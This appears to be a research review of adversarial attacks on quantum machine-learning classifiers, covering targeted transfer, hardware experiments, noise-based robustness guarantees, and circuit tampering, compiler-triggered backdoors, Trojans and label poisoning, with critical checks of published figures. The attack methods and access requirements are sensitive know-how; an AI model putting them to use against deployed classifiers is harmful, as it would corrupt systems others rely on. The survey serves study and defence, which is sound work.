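Researchers have known since at least 2016 that chosen labels transfer poorly between classical networks. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that a second model rarely predicted the target label, even when the attacker made larger changes. Later studies agree:

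- An entry described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) had untargeted success rates close to or above 90% on many undefended networks. The team's targeted version did "not transfer well". When the team randomly varied the images while building targeted attacks, the networks typically output a wrong label other than the target.
- *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found significantly higher transfer for untargeted attacks, although it counted a targeted attack as successful if the target was anywhere among the model's five most probable classes.
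- *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports a mean expected rate of targeted transfer of 0.02, and no starting image exceeded 0.6.

The problem was still current in 2025, when *Everywhere Attack* (2025) proposed a method designed to improve targeted transfer.

The gap between targeted and untargeted transfer may be smaller for today's quantum classifiers because they have fewer classes. If errors were spread evenly across the wrong classes, a transferred error would hit a given target one time in three with four classes, but one time in 999 on ImageNet. The benchmark's two photograph tasks have only two classes each, so targeted and untargeted transfer are the same on them.

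No published study appears to have measured how well targeted attacks transfer to a quantum classifier. Lu and colleagues used untargeted attacks to make their transfer examples, and Anil and colleagues tested targeted patterns only on the models they were made for. The symbol images used by Wendlinger and colleagues would suit such a test if the target weren't the plus sign, which untargeted attacks already tend to produce.

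*Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* proposes a defence that flags an image as a possible attack if a classical and a quantum model disagree about it. With the convolutional network and the 500-layer quantum classifier, it flagged 736 of 1,000 attacked clothing images and 227 of 1,000 clean ones. If one image in 100 were an attack, about 97% of the flags would be false alarms. An untargeted attack that fools both models can still trigger a flag, because they may choose different wrong classes. Targeted transfer matters here because an attacker has to make both models output the same wrong class to avoid detection.

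## Experiments on quantum hardware

An attack that works in a simulator may fail on a real quantum processor, because every gate adds noise to the classifier's output. West and colleagues therefore call real hardware the true test of how vulnerable quantum classifiers are. The main experiments use one to 20 qubits, and only one experiment has more than two classes.

### Medical images on ten qubits

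Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits*, reported the first experiment on quantum adversarial learning. They used ten qubits of a 36-qubit superconducting chip to classify MRI scans, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, as showing a hand or a breast. Each pixel sets the angle of a rotation, and the classifier adds a trainable angle to it. The classifier repeatedly measures one output qubit and averages the results to a number between −1 and 1. It labels the scan "breast" if the average is negative and "hand" otherwise.

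The team trained the classifier with gradients measured on the chip. The classifier correctly classified 92% of 500 training images and 97% of 100 test images.

The attack was untargeted and white-box. Ren and colleagues computed the altered images on an ordinary computer, using gradient ascent on the loss, and then gave them to the chip. It misclassified all 100 altered test images, although the changes were almost imperceptible. They repeated the experiment with the handwritten digits 0 and 1, and the chip also misclassified altered digits.

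An attacker who knew the trained angles could build the attack by simulating ten qubits, without using the chip. Ren and colleagues point out that this works only if the processor is accurate enough to behave like its simulation. Their two-qubit gates had an average fidelity of 99.4%.

The chip gave some wrong answers with low confidence. For one altered scan of a hand, the output was −0.26, which corresponds to a probability of 0.63 for "breast".

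### Quantum states on the same chip

The second task used quantum states that the chip itself produced. The qubits start in an alternating pattern of 0s and 1s and then interact for about 400 nanoseconds. The pattern survives if the qubits' energies differ strongly from one to the next (a localised state) and fades if they differ only slightly (a thermal state). A classifier with 150 trainable angles learned to distinguish the two almost perfectly.

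Ren and colleagues attacked each state by applying three small rotations to each qubit before the interaction began. This time they optimised the attack on the chip, using measured gradients. In the results they show for 20 states, the classifier mistook all ten localised states for thermal ones but only five of the ten thermal states for localised ones.

With two classes, every successful untargeted attack is also a successful targeted one, so these figures are also targeted success rates, 100% for the target "thermal" and 50% for the target "localised". Even with only two classes, one may be easier to reach than the other. But with ten states per class, the true rate behind the 50% could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

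The attacks were allowed to make large changes. Each of the three rotations on a qubit could be up to 0.5 radians, and two of them turn the qubit about the same axis, so together they can tilt it by 1 radian. If all ten qubits tilted that far, the fidelity between the original and altered states would be only 0.07, though the optimised attacks may have used much smaller angles. As a check, Ren and colleagues measured each qubit and found that the altered localised and thermal states still had clearly different patterns.

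### Adversarial training on the chip

Ren and colleagues then retrained the MRI classifier from random starting angles, with ten original and ten altered images in each batch. After about 25 passes, its accuracy was close to 100% on both kinds of image. In one example, the output for an altered scan of a hand went from −0.26 before retraining to 0.18 afterwards, which is correct but only narrowly, with a probability of 0.59 for "hand". At that probability, the classification is certified to hold only against changes to the input state with an infidelity below 0.008.

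The altered images came from an attack on the original classifier, so this test has the same weakness as Wendlinger and Tscharke's. Ren and colleagues claim immunity only to perturbations generated by the same strategy.

### Twenty qubits and Mask-FGSM

*Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* goes further by measuring how strong an attack must be to succeed. It uses 20 qubits of a 72-qubit chip and two tasks, each with two classes:

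- **Letters.** The classifier distinguishes handwritten Qs from Ts, using 169 pixels of each image as rotation angles. It classified 96% of test images correctly.
- **Cluster states.** These are chains of entangled qubits, which the experimenters then rotate. The classifier has to tell small rotations ("non-excited") from large ones ("excited"), and it did so with 100% accuracy.

Measuring a full gradient for one letter takes 338 circuits, two for each pixel. The researchers reduced this number with Mask-FGSM, which works as follows:

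1. Measure the gradient of the loss for every pixel on 20 sample images.
2. Average the size of each pixel's gradient, ignoring its sign, and select the 15% of pixels with the largest averages.
3. For each new image, measure the gradient only for the selected pixels, apply FGSM to them and leave the rest alone.

The selected pixels, about 25 of the 169, accounted for roughly 90% of the total gradient. An attack on a new letter therefore needs only about 50 circuits. Leaving out the small gradients also avoids many steps that noise would send in the wrong direction. For the cluster states, the attack changed the rotation angles of eight of the 20 qubits.

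The same mask works for targeted and untargeted attacks here because there are only two classes. With more classes, the pixels that matter most for reaching one wrong class may not matter for another, so a targeted attacker might need a separate mask for each target.

### How close the attacks came to the certified bound

The researchers increased the strength of the attack in steps and measured the probability of the correct class at each step. They fitted a curve to find the attack strength at which this probability fell to 0.5, the decision boundary. They also reconstructed the state of the output qubit and calculated how far it had moved from its original state at that strength.

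The infidelity at the boundary exceeded the certified bound by an average of 0.0030 for ten letters and 0.0033 for ten cluster states. The researchers conclude that the attack is nearly optimal and the bound nearly tight.

However, these are infidelities of the single output qubit, not of the 20-qubit input. In their review of the experiment, Guan and Ying define the threshold as the infidelity between the two input states, which is always at least as large as the output infidelity and may be much larger. For instance, rotating eight qubits of a cluster state by 0.3 radians each gives an input infidelity of about 0.17 in a noiseless circuit, even if the output qubit's state hardly changes.

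The close match thus shows that the attack moved the output qubit almost straight to the boundary, but a smaller change to the letter or the cluster state might also have succeeded.

### Robustness scores

The 20-qubit study also gives each classifier a robustness score. It first converts the probability p of one class to L = ln(p/(1 − p)), which avoids the flattening of probabilities near 0 and 1. The sensitivity S is the change in L caused by the attack, divided by the strength of the attack. The score is the average of

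1/(1 + eˢ)

over 200 samples. A score of 0.5 means that the attack has no effect, and a score near 0 means that it has a large one.

| Task | Score after ordinary training | Score after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.0089 | 0.330 |
| Cluster states | 0.105 | 0.339 |

Adversarial training raised both scores considerably. Accuracy on attacked letters was then 87%, but accuracy on clean letters fell from 96% to 88%.

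According to the researchers, this training turns the gradient away from the perturbations it uses, so those perturbations affect the output less. They found a strong correlation between a sample's sensitivity and how closely the perturbation lined up with the gradient. If this explanation is right, an attacker could get around the defence by measuring the retrained model's gradient and following it in its new direction.

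### A score 64 times higher

After ordinary training, the quantum classifier's score on the letters was more than 64 times that of a classical network with 167 trainable parameters. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in the processor.

The 64-fold ratio between the scores exaggerates the difference in sensitivity because, at high sensitivities, the score falls exponentially as sensitivity rises. If all images were equally sensitive, a score of 0.0089 would correspond to a sensitivity of 4.7, and a score 64 times lower to one of 8.9. The classical network would then be less than twice as sensitive as the quantum classifier.

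The evidence that noise is responsible is also weak. To test this explanation, the researchers simulated noiseless three-qubit classifiers and classical networks of ten different sizes. Neither kind was consistently better, and both averaged about 0.08. The researchers contrast these scores with the 0.33 measured on the chip, but that classifier had been adversarially trained. The fairer comparison is with the chip's score after ordinary training, 0.0089, about a ninth of the noiseless average. If noise were the main influence on these scores, the chip should have scored higher.

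The classical scores are also inconsistent. The 64-fold ratio implies a score of at most 0.00014 for the 167-parameter network, but a network of the same size scored 0.075 in the simulations. The score evidently depends heavily on details of the training or the attack. A better test would be to run the same trained 20-qubit circuit on the chip and in a noiseless simulator, with the same altered images.

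### Do weaker gradients make a classifier robust?

The 20-qubit study models the noise as a uniform shrinking of the output. If z is the noiseless output, between −1 and 1, the noisy output is uz, where u is the fraction of the signal that survives all the layers. For small perturbations, sensitivity is then multiplied by

u(1 − z²) / (1 − u²z²),

which is below 1 whenever there is noise. If z is 0.8 and half of the signal survives, the output falls to 0.4 and the sensitivity to 21% of its noiseless value.

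Noise that only multiplies the classifier's output by a positive number doesn't move the decision boundary, because the classifier's answer depends only on the output's sign. Any altered image that fools the noiseless classifier therefore also fools the noisy one.

Hardware noise makes the gradient harder to measure. If noise halves the signal, an attacker needs about four times as many measurements for the same relative precision. An attacker can avoid this problem by computing gradients in a simulator, as Ren and colleagues did.

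The 20-qubit study describes this effect as gradient masking, not an "unconditional algorithmic superiority". It adds that more noise would eventually prevent the classifier from recognising clean images. According to *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), attackers can bypass gradient masking by approximating the gradient.

Noise on real hardware isn't perfectly uniform. For example, qubits tend to decay towards 0, which can shift the model's decision boundary and make some attacks fail and others succeed. The experiment doesn't show whether such shifts favour the defender.

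### A guarantee that improves with noise

A theoretical result seems to contradict this. *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries* (2020) derives a robustness guarantee that becomes stronger as depolarising noise increases. The proof uses differential privacy, a method that adds noise so that small changes to an input have a limited effect on the output. Jin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor*, give the guarantee as

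T < p/(2(1 − p)) · (√(P/(1 − P)) − 1),

where p is the probability that noise replaces the state with a completely random one, and P is the noisy classifier's probability for its answer. T is the trace distance between the original and altered states, which is the most that the probability of any measurement outcome can differ between them.

For a two-class model that would give its answer a probability of 0.95 without noise, the guarantee grows with the noise level p. It covers changes up to a trace distance of 0.12 when p is 0.1, 0.31 when p is 0.5 and 0.42 when p is 0.9. But the noiseless model already has a better guarantee, because an attacker must lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.5 to change its answer, which takes a trace distance of at least 0.45. In this example, noise strengthens the guarantee from one particular proof but doesn't make the model harder to fool.

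Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness of Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Examples through Quantum Noise*, derive a similar robustness guarantee for deliberately added random rotations. They tested it in simulations using noise data from a seven-qubit IBM device, not on the device itself.

### Four classes on trapped ions

In *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks*, Brügmann and colleagues (2026) attacked a classifier for the same four symbols that Wendlinger and Tscharke used. They compressed each image to 16 numbers, so the classifier needed only four qubits. They trained it in a noiseless simulator, where it correctly classified 88.5% of 1,000 training images and 87.5% of 200 test images.

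The best-known figures from this work are also simulated. Untargeted PGD changed the prediction for 840 of the 1,000 training images, and accuracy reportedly fell from 92.4% to 1.07%. The second figure doesn't cover all 1,000 images. Among the 840 successes:

- 791 images went from a correct answer to a wrong one.
- 40 went from one wrong answer to another.
- 9 went from a wrong answer to the correct one.

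Nine out of 840 is 1.07%, so this is the accuracy on the images for which the attack had already succeeded. The starting figure of 92.4% may have two digits swapped, because by these counts the classifier was initially right on 94.2% of the 840 images.

With the 160 images that resisted the attack included, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 10.3%. This is still a severe drop, but it required a large budget. The budget limits the change to each of the 16 compressed numbers, not to each pixel. The following table covers the 885 images that the classifier initially got right.

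| Budget | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.9% |
| 0.3 | 74.6% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% |
| 0.7 | 35.0% |
| 1.0 | 10.6% |

For the hardware test, the device's physical constraints limited the attack to changing some of the encoded values. Under this restriction, PGD succeeded in simulation for only 338 of the 885 images. The team chose 50 of these at random and ran them on a 12-qubit trapped-ion processor.

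In the simulator, the classifier was right on all 50 clean images and wrong on all 50 altered ones. On the quantum processor, it was right on 32 of the clean images (64%) and 28 of the altered ones (56%). A difference of four images is too small to show that the attack affected accuracy. In a third test, the team disturbed the circuit while it processed the clean images, to imitate the altered inputs. The classifier got 34 right (68%), two more than without the disturbance.

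Noise probably explains most of this. On a scale from −1 to 1, the processor's four outputs for a clean image differed from the simulator's by an average of 0.31, while the attack changed the simulator's outputs by an average of only 0.17.

Brügmann and colleagues call the disturbance successful because the outputs it produced were closest to those for the altered images, with an average difference of 0.124. But the average difference from the clean outputs was almost the same, at 0.127. The device experiment shows that an outside disturbance can affect a classifier's outputs, but not that it can reliably cause errors.

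According to a summary of a report for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, adversarial examples built in simulation keep part of their effect on superconducting and trapped-ion processors. Noise lowered the misclassification rates.

### The missing multi-class targeted attack

No published experiment on a quantum processor appears to include a targeted attack on a classifier with more than two classes. Ren and colleagues and the 20-qubit study used only two classes, so their results can't distinguish targeted from untargeted attacks. The trapped-ion experiment used four classes, but its attack was untargeted and its results include only accuracy.

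Jin and colleagues came closest. They built a classifier that processes small patches of an image in turn and ran it on a single trapped barium ion. Their attack explicitly aims for a chosen wrong class. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many candidate images, combines them and makes random changes. Each candidate's score is

w₀ · (probability of the chosen class) − w₁ · (difference from the original image),

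where the weights w₀ and w₁ balance success against visibility. The attacker needs only the classifier's output probabilities, not its gradients.

On the ion, however, they tested only the digits 0 and 1. Accuracy was 92% on 100 clean images and 88% on attacked ones, a difference of four images. They also report that accuracy fell from 93.5% to 78.1% for three digits. These results are labelled "quantum computer", but according to a footnote they come from a simulation of the device's noise. Even with three digits, they don't report how often the classifier chose the attacker's class.

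The small drop in accuracy on the ion is weak evidence of robustness. In the noiseless simulation, accuracy was still 90% under the same kind of attack, so the search may have been poor at finding images that the model misclassifies. Jin and colleagues write that gradient attacks are infeasible because their system isn't differentiable, but an attacker who knew the model could compute gradients in a simulator. Each rotation angle is a weighted sum of pixel values, and the measured probabilities change smoothly with these angles.

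A multi-class test on hardware would have to account for errors caused by noise alone. In the trapped-ion experiment, the processor misclassified 36% of the clean images. If every error counted as a success, an untargeted attack would have a 36% success rate even if it had no effect. A targeted attack would have a 12% success rate if those errors were spread evenly over the three wrong classes. Running each image without an attack, with an untargeted attack, and with an attack targeting each wrong class would show how much control the attacker has over the output.

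## Attacks that alter the circuit or the training data

An attacker who can add gates to the circuit or mislabel training data can cause errors on many inputs at once, without optimising a change for each one. These attacks can also be targeted or untargeted, but in this research "targeted" often means that the attack affects inputs from one true class, not that it forces one chosen output.

### Extra gates in a circuit that compares states

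Kumar, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *SQUASH*, attack a hybrid network in which classical layers reduce an image to two numbers and a two-qubit circuit processes them. The network classifies images partly by measuring the similarity of two quantum states. It uses a SWAP test, which adds a helper qubit and exchanges the two states only if the helper is 1. Measuring the helper afterwards gives 0 with probability

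P(0) = (1 + F)/2,

where F is the fidelity between the states. Identical states always give 0, while perfectly distinguishable ones give 0 half of the time.

The victim downloads the network from a public repository, along with a malicious configuration file that inserts extra SWAP tests. The untargeted attack inserts them indiscriminately, including on the helper qubit, which makes the measured similarities unreliable. The targeted attack is meant to make an input look more similar to a reference state from the attacker's chosen class than to one from the correct class.

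Kumar and colleagues simulated both attacks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Task | No attack | Untargeted, two tests | Untargeted, three tests | Targeted, attacked class | Targeted, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | 95.7 | 35.2 | 21.8 | 19.1 | 57.1 |
| Cats and dogs | 91.4 | 30.9 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 54.1 |
| Ten digits | 93.9 | 32.6 | 19.3 | 20.9 | 85.2 |
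| Ten kinds of photograph | 78.4 | 27.2 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 73.9 |

The targeted attack also uses two SWAP tests, so the two-test column is the fairer comparison. With ten digits, overall accuracy was 85% under the targeted attack and 33% under the untargeted one, so a user would be less likely to notice the targeted attack.

These measurements don't match the stated goal of the targeted attack. If the attacker made the network read other digits as 3s, accuracy on real 3s should stay high. Kumar and colleagues instead count a drop in accuracy on the chosen class as success. With two digits, about 81% of the attacked digit's images were therefore read as the other digit. With ten digits, the network could have read the misclassified images as any of the other nine.

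Some of the figures also look unreliable. In both photograph tasks, the loss and the accuracy on the attacked class are identical to the untargeted results with three tests. For ten digits, the overall accuracy is exactly what results from assuming that the other nine digits kept the clean accuracy of 92.3%:

(20.94 + 9 × 92.3)/10 = 85.164.

It may therefore be calculated rather than measured. The printed algorithm is also a problem, because its targeted branch multiplies the input state by e^(iδ) instead of adding SWAP gates. If δ is a single number, this leaves every fidelity unchanged, so it can't make the input look closer to any class.

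### A fault that appears when the circuit is compiled

A quantum processor can run only a few types of gate, so a compiler has to translate each circuit into these gates. An approximate translation often works better than an exact one because it needs fewer of the error-prone two-qubit gates. In one example from *QDoor* (2023), approximation cut the number of controlled-NOT gates from 32 to 16 and improved accuracy on two IBM processors.

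The QDoor attack exploits the small difference between a circuit and its compiled version. The attacker trains the original circuit to classify correctly while training its likely compiled versions to misbehave. A user who tests the downloaded circuit before compiling it finds nothing wrong.

The attack has three versions. The indiscriminate version pushes the compiled circuit's loss on the correct label towards 5 for all training inputs. The "targeted" version pushes it towards 4, but only for inputs from one class. With four classes, either value guarantees an error, but neither objective favours a particular wrong answer. The "targeted" version is therefore an untargeted attack on one source class.

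On IBM's Melbourne processor, this version lowered the accuracy of a model that classifies four digits to 2.1% on the attacked digit, compared with 57.4% for a clean circuit. Accuracy on the other three digits averaged 55.3%. The indiscriminate version lowered accuracy across all four digits to 7.8%. Before compilation, both tampered circuits were about 62% accurate. *QDoor* doesn't report which wrong digits the model predicted in place of the attacked one.

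The third version is a backdoor, which does force a chosen output. Its trigger occupies one of the eight qubits, and the attacker trains the compiled circuit to give a preset label whenever the trigger is present. The results are true target hit rates:

| Task and processor | Accuracy without trigger | Target hit rate with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits, Melbourne | 57.4% | 68.6% |
| Four digits, Cambridge | 51.3% | 62.7% |
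| Four kinds of clothing, Melbourne | 58.2% | 78.6% |
| Four kinds of clothing, Cambridge | 47.9% | 81.1% |

These results show targeted attacks on quantum hardware against models with more than two classes, which experiments with small input changes have not shown. But the attacker trained these models to respond to the trigger. The attack also depends on how the user compiles the circuit. On the noisier Cambridge processor, only two of the tested compiler tolerances reliably activated it.

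### A Trojan that ignores the input

*QTrojan* (Chu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) places the trigger in a configuration file instead of the input. The attacker supplies a circuit with extra gates before and after its angle-encoding layer. These gates do nothing unless the configuration file contains the trigger. When it does, the first gates rotate each qubit to a state that the encoding rotation can't change, and the later ones rotate it to a state the attacker has chosen. The rest of the circuit then receives the same state for every image.

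In a simulation with four digits, the model was 58.6% accurate with the ordinary file, the same as a clean model. With the triggered file, it output the preset digit for every image. Retraining on clean data doesn't remove the extra gates, so the attack still works. But to force a particular digit, the attacker needs a fixed state that the user's trained circuit will classify as that digit. Chu and colleagues don't explain how the attacker would choose this state before the user has trained the circuit.

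Whether QTrojan is targeted depends on the encoding. When *QDoor* tested it on a two-class model with amplitude encoding, the extra gates couldn't fully hide the input. The model assigned some inputs from each class to the other, so the attack was indiscriminate.

The same comparison lists a clean accuracy of 0% for QTrojan on digits before compilation. This figure is misleading, because Chu and colleagues measure clean accuracy with the trigger off. Even with the trigger on, a model that always outputs the same one of four equally common digits would be right 25% of the time.

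### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

The more common way to build a backdoor is to add a trigger to some training images and label them with the attacker's chosen class. In an example from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (2026), a small triangle in the bottom right corner makes the model classify any digit as a 6.

Small quantum circuits can have trouble learning both the real task and the trigger. In Chu and colleagues' simulations, an ordinary poisoned backdoor reached its target 68.75% of the time when classifying four digits, but lowered clean accuracy from 58.6% to 43%. Zhang and colleagues' HarmQ trigger achieved both a very high success rate and high clean accuracy, so this isn't a general limit. *Backdoor Attacks against Hybrid Classical-Quantum Neural Networks* (2024) found that hybrid networks need larger triggers than classical convolutional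 networks.

The attacker may need to know little about the model. In *A backdoor attack against quantum neural networks with limited information*, Huang and Zhang (2023) optimise the attack using the dataset, without relying on a particular circuit or encoding, and poison only a small part of the training data. Razavi-Far and colleagues describe a 2025 black-box attack by Zhao and colleagues that uses a learned universal perturbation as the trigger. The attacker adds this pattern to a small share of the training images, and later to any input they want the model to misclassify.

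A universal perturbation used against a clean model has to exploit existing decision boundaries, whereas a backdoor attack uses training to move the boundaries so that the model assigns inputs containing the trigger pattern to the attacker's chosen class.

If all poisoned images share a trigger, defenders can search for the pattern it leaves, so the input-aware attack creates a different trigger for each input. As a defense, *QSentry* (2025) proposes looking for backdoors in the model's measurement results by grouping similar results and checking for anomalies.

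### Indiscriminate data poisoning

*Adversarial Data Poisoning Attacks on Quantum Machine Learning in the NISQ Era* (Kundu and Ghosh, 2024) presents QUID (Quantum Indiscriminate Data Poisoning), an attack that changes only training labels and aims to make a model fail on ordinary inputs without any trigger. QUID encodes each selected image as a quantum state, compares that state with those of the other training images, and gives the image the label of the class whose states are furthest away on average. The attacker doesn't have to train a model to find these labels.

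The table shows test accuracy for a simulated four-digit model with noise:

| Share of training data relabelled | Random labels | QUID |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 10% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| 30% | 92.3% | 82.3% |
| 50% | 89.9% | 31.6% |
| 70% | 53.3% | 1.0% |

Label counts explain much of this pattern. If QUID gives all the relabelled 0s the same wrong label, that label becomes as common as the correct one when 50% of the 0s are relabelled, and more common beyond that. Random relabelling spreads the errors over three wrong digits, so even at 70%, each wrong digit would get only about 23% of the 0s, while 30% would keep the correct label.

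An accuracy of 1% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must have learned a consistent set of wrong labels. Its errors may therefore be quite predictable, although the attacker didn't choose them. The distances between encoded images determine which wrong label each digit gets.

QUID has little effect on this model when the attacker can relabel only a tenth of the data, so the largest drops in accuracy require relabeling much more of it. Under a noise model of IBM's Brisbane processor, changing half of the labels with QUID reduced accuracy from 83.1% to 10.3%, while random labels reduced it to 71.7%. Nowmi and colleagues later found that models with amplitude encoding were more vulnerable to QUID than those with angle encoding.

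Kundu and Ghosh suggest, but don't test, a targeted version that relabels only one class. This would also attack a source class without necessarily forcing a chosen output. To force one, the attacker could give all the relabelled images the same wrong label. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this with a two-class intrusion detector, relabelling 5%, 10% or 15% of the malicious training samples as benign.

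That study calculates the poisoning success rate over all malicious test samples, but the FGSM success rate over only those that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a clean detector misses 10 of 100 malicious samples and a poisoned one misses 15, the poisoning success rate is 15%, even though poisoning increased the error rate by only 5 percentage points.

### Access to the model instead of the input

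The attacks require different kinds of access:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Which inputs it affects |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the model itself | The model's gradients and control of the input | Each altered input |
| SQUASH | A way to change the circuit through its configuration file | All inputs or one class |
| QTrojan | Control of the circuit design and the configuration file | All inputs while the trigger is active |
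| QDoor | Control of training and knowledge of the compiler | All inputs, one class, or inputs with the trigger |
| Poisoned backdoor | Some of the training data and, later, control of the input | Inputs with the trigger |
| QUID | The training data and the encoding circuit | Potentially all inputs |

None of the tampering attacks needs gradients at test time, but they aren't always easier to carry out. QDoor's attacker has to know the training data, the circuit and its parameters, the processor's gate set and roughly how closely the compiler will approximate the circuit. QUID's attacker needs to know much less but must be able to alter the data before training. Kundu and Ghosh have in mind an insider at a quantum cloud provider, or someone who has broken into its systems.

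### Is a quantum Trojan a powerful targeted attack?

Razavi-Far and colleagues call a quantum Trojan "a powerful targeted attack" because it gives the attacker control over the output with a high success rate. This description fits HarmQ's trigger and QDoor's backdoor version, which had hit rates of 63% to 81% in the four-class tests above. It fits QTrojan only in a narrow sense, because the active trigger sends every image to the chosen class. The attacker can't redirect one image and leave the next one alone, and a user would soon notice that the model gives the same answer to everything.

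The description doesn't fit circuit tampering in general. SQUASH and the "targeted" version of QDoor have only been shown to cause errors on a selected class. The survey's references for Trojans also include an attack on shared quantum computers that occupies qubits so that other users' circuits need more SWAP gates, up to 55% more according to Kumar and colleagues. The extra gates can make results less accurate, but the attack doesn't select a wrong class.

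Tampering is hard to compare with small input perturbations because it has no equivalent perturbation budget. A changed circuit can misclassify an untouched image, even though the infidelity between the original and attacked inputs is zero. The certified bound of Guan and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when both inputs go through the same circuit. Backdoor triggers change the input, but the change may not be small, especially if the trigger takes up a whole qubit.

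Untargeted attacks are still never harder than targeted ones if both attackers can make the same changes and are tested on the same inputs. Published comparisons don't meet these conditions. In SQUASH's two-digit test, the targeted attack reduced accuracy to 19.1% and the untargeted attack with two SWAP tests reduced it to 35.2%, but the first figure covers one digit and the second covers both.

These attacks also need different defences. Adversarial training prepares a model for altered inputs, but it can't remove gates that an attacker inserts later. Kumar and colleagues suggest checking the circuit for unexpected SWAP gates and verifying where configuration files come from. To detect QDoor, a user would need to test the compiled circuit as well as the original. Retraining on trusted data can weaken a backdoor created by poisoned data, but it leaves QTrojan's extra gates in place.
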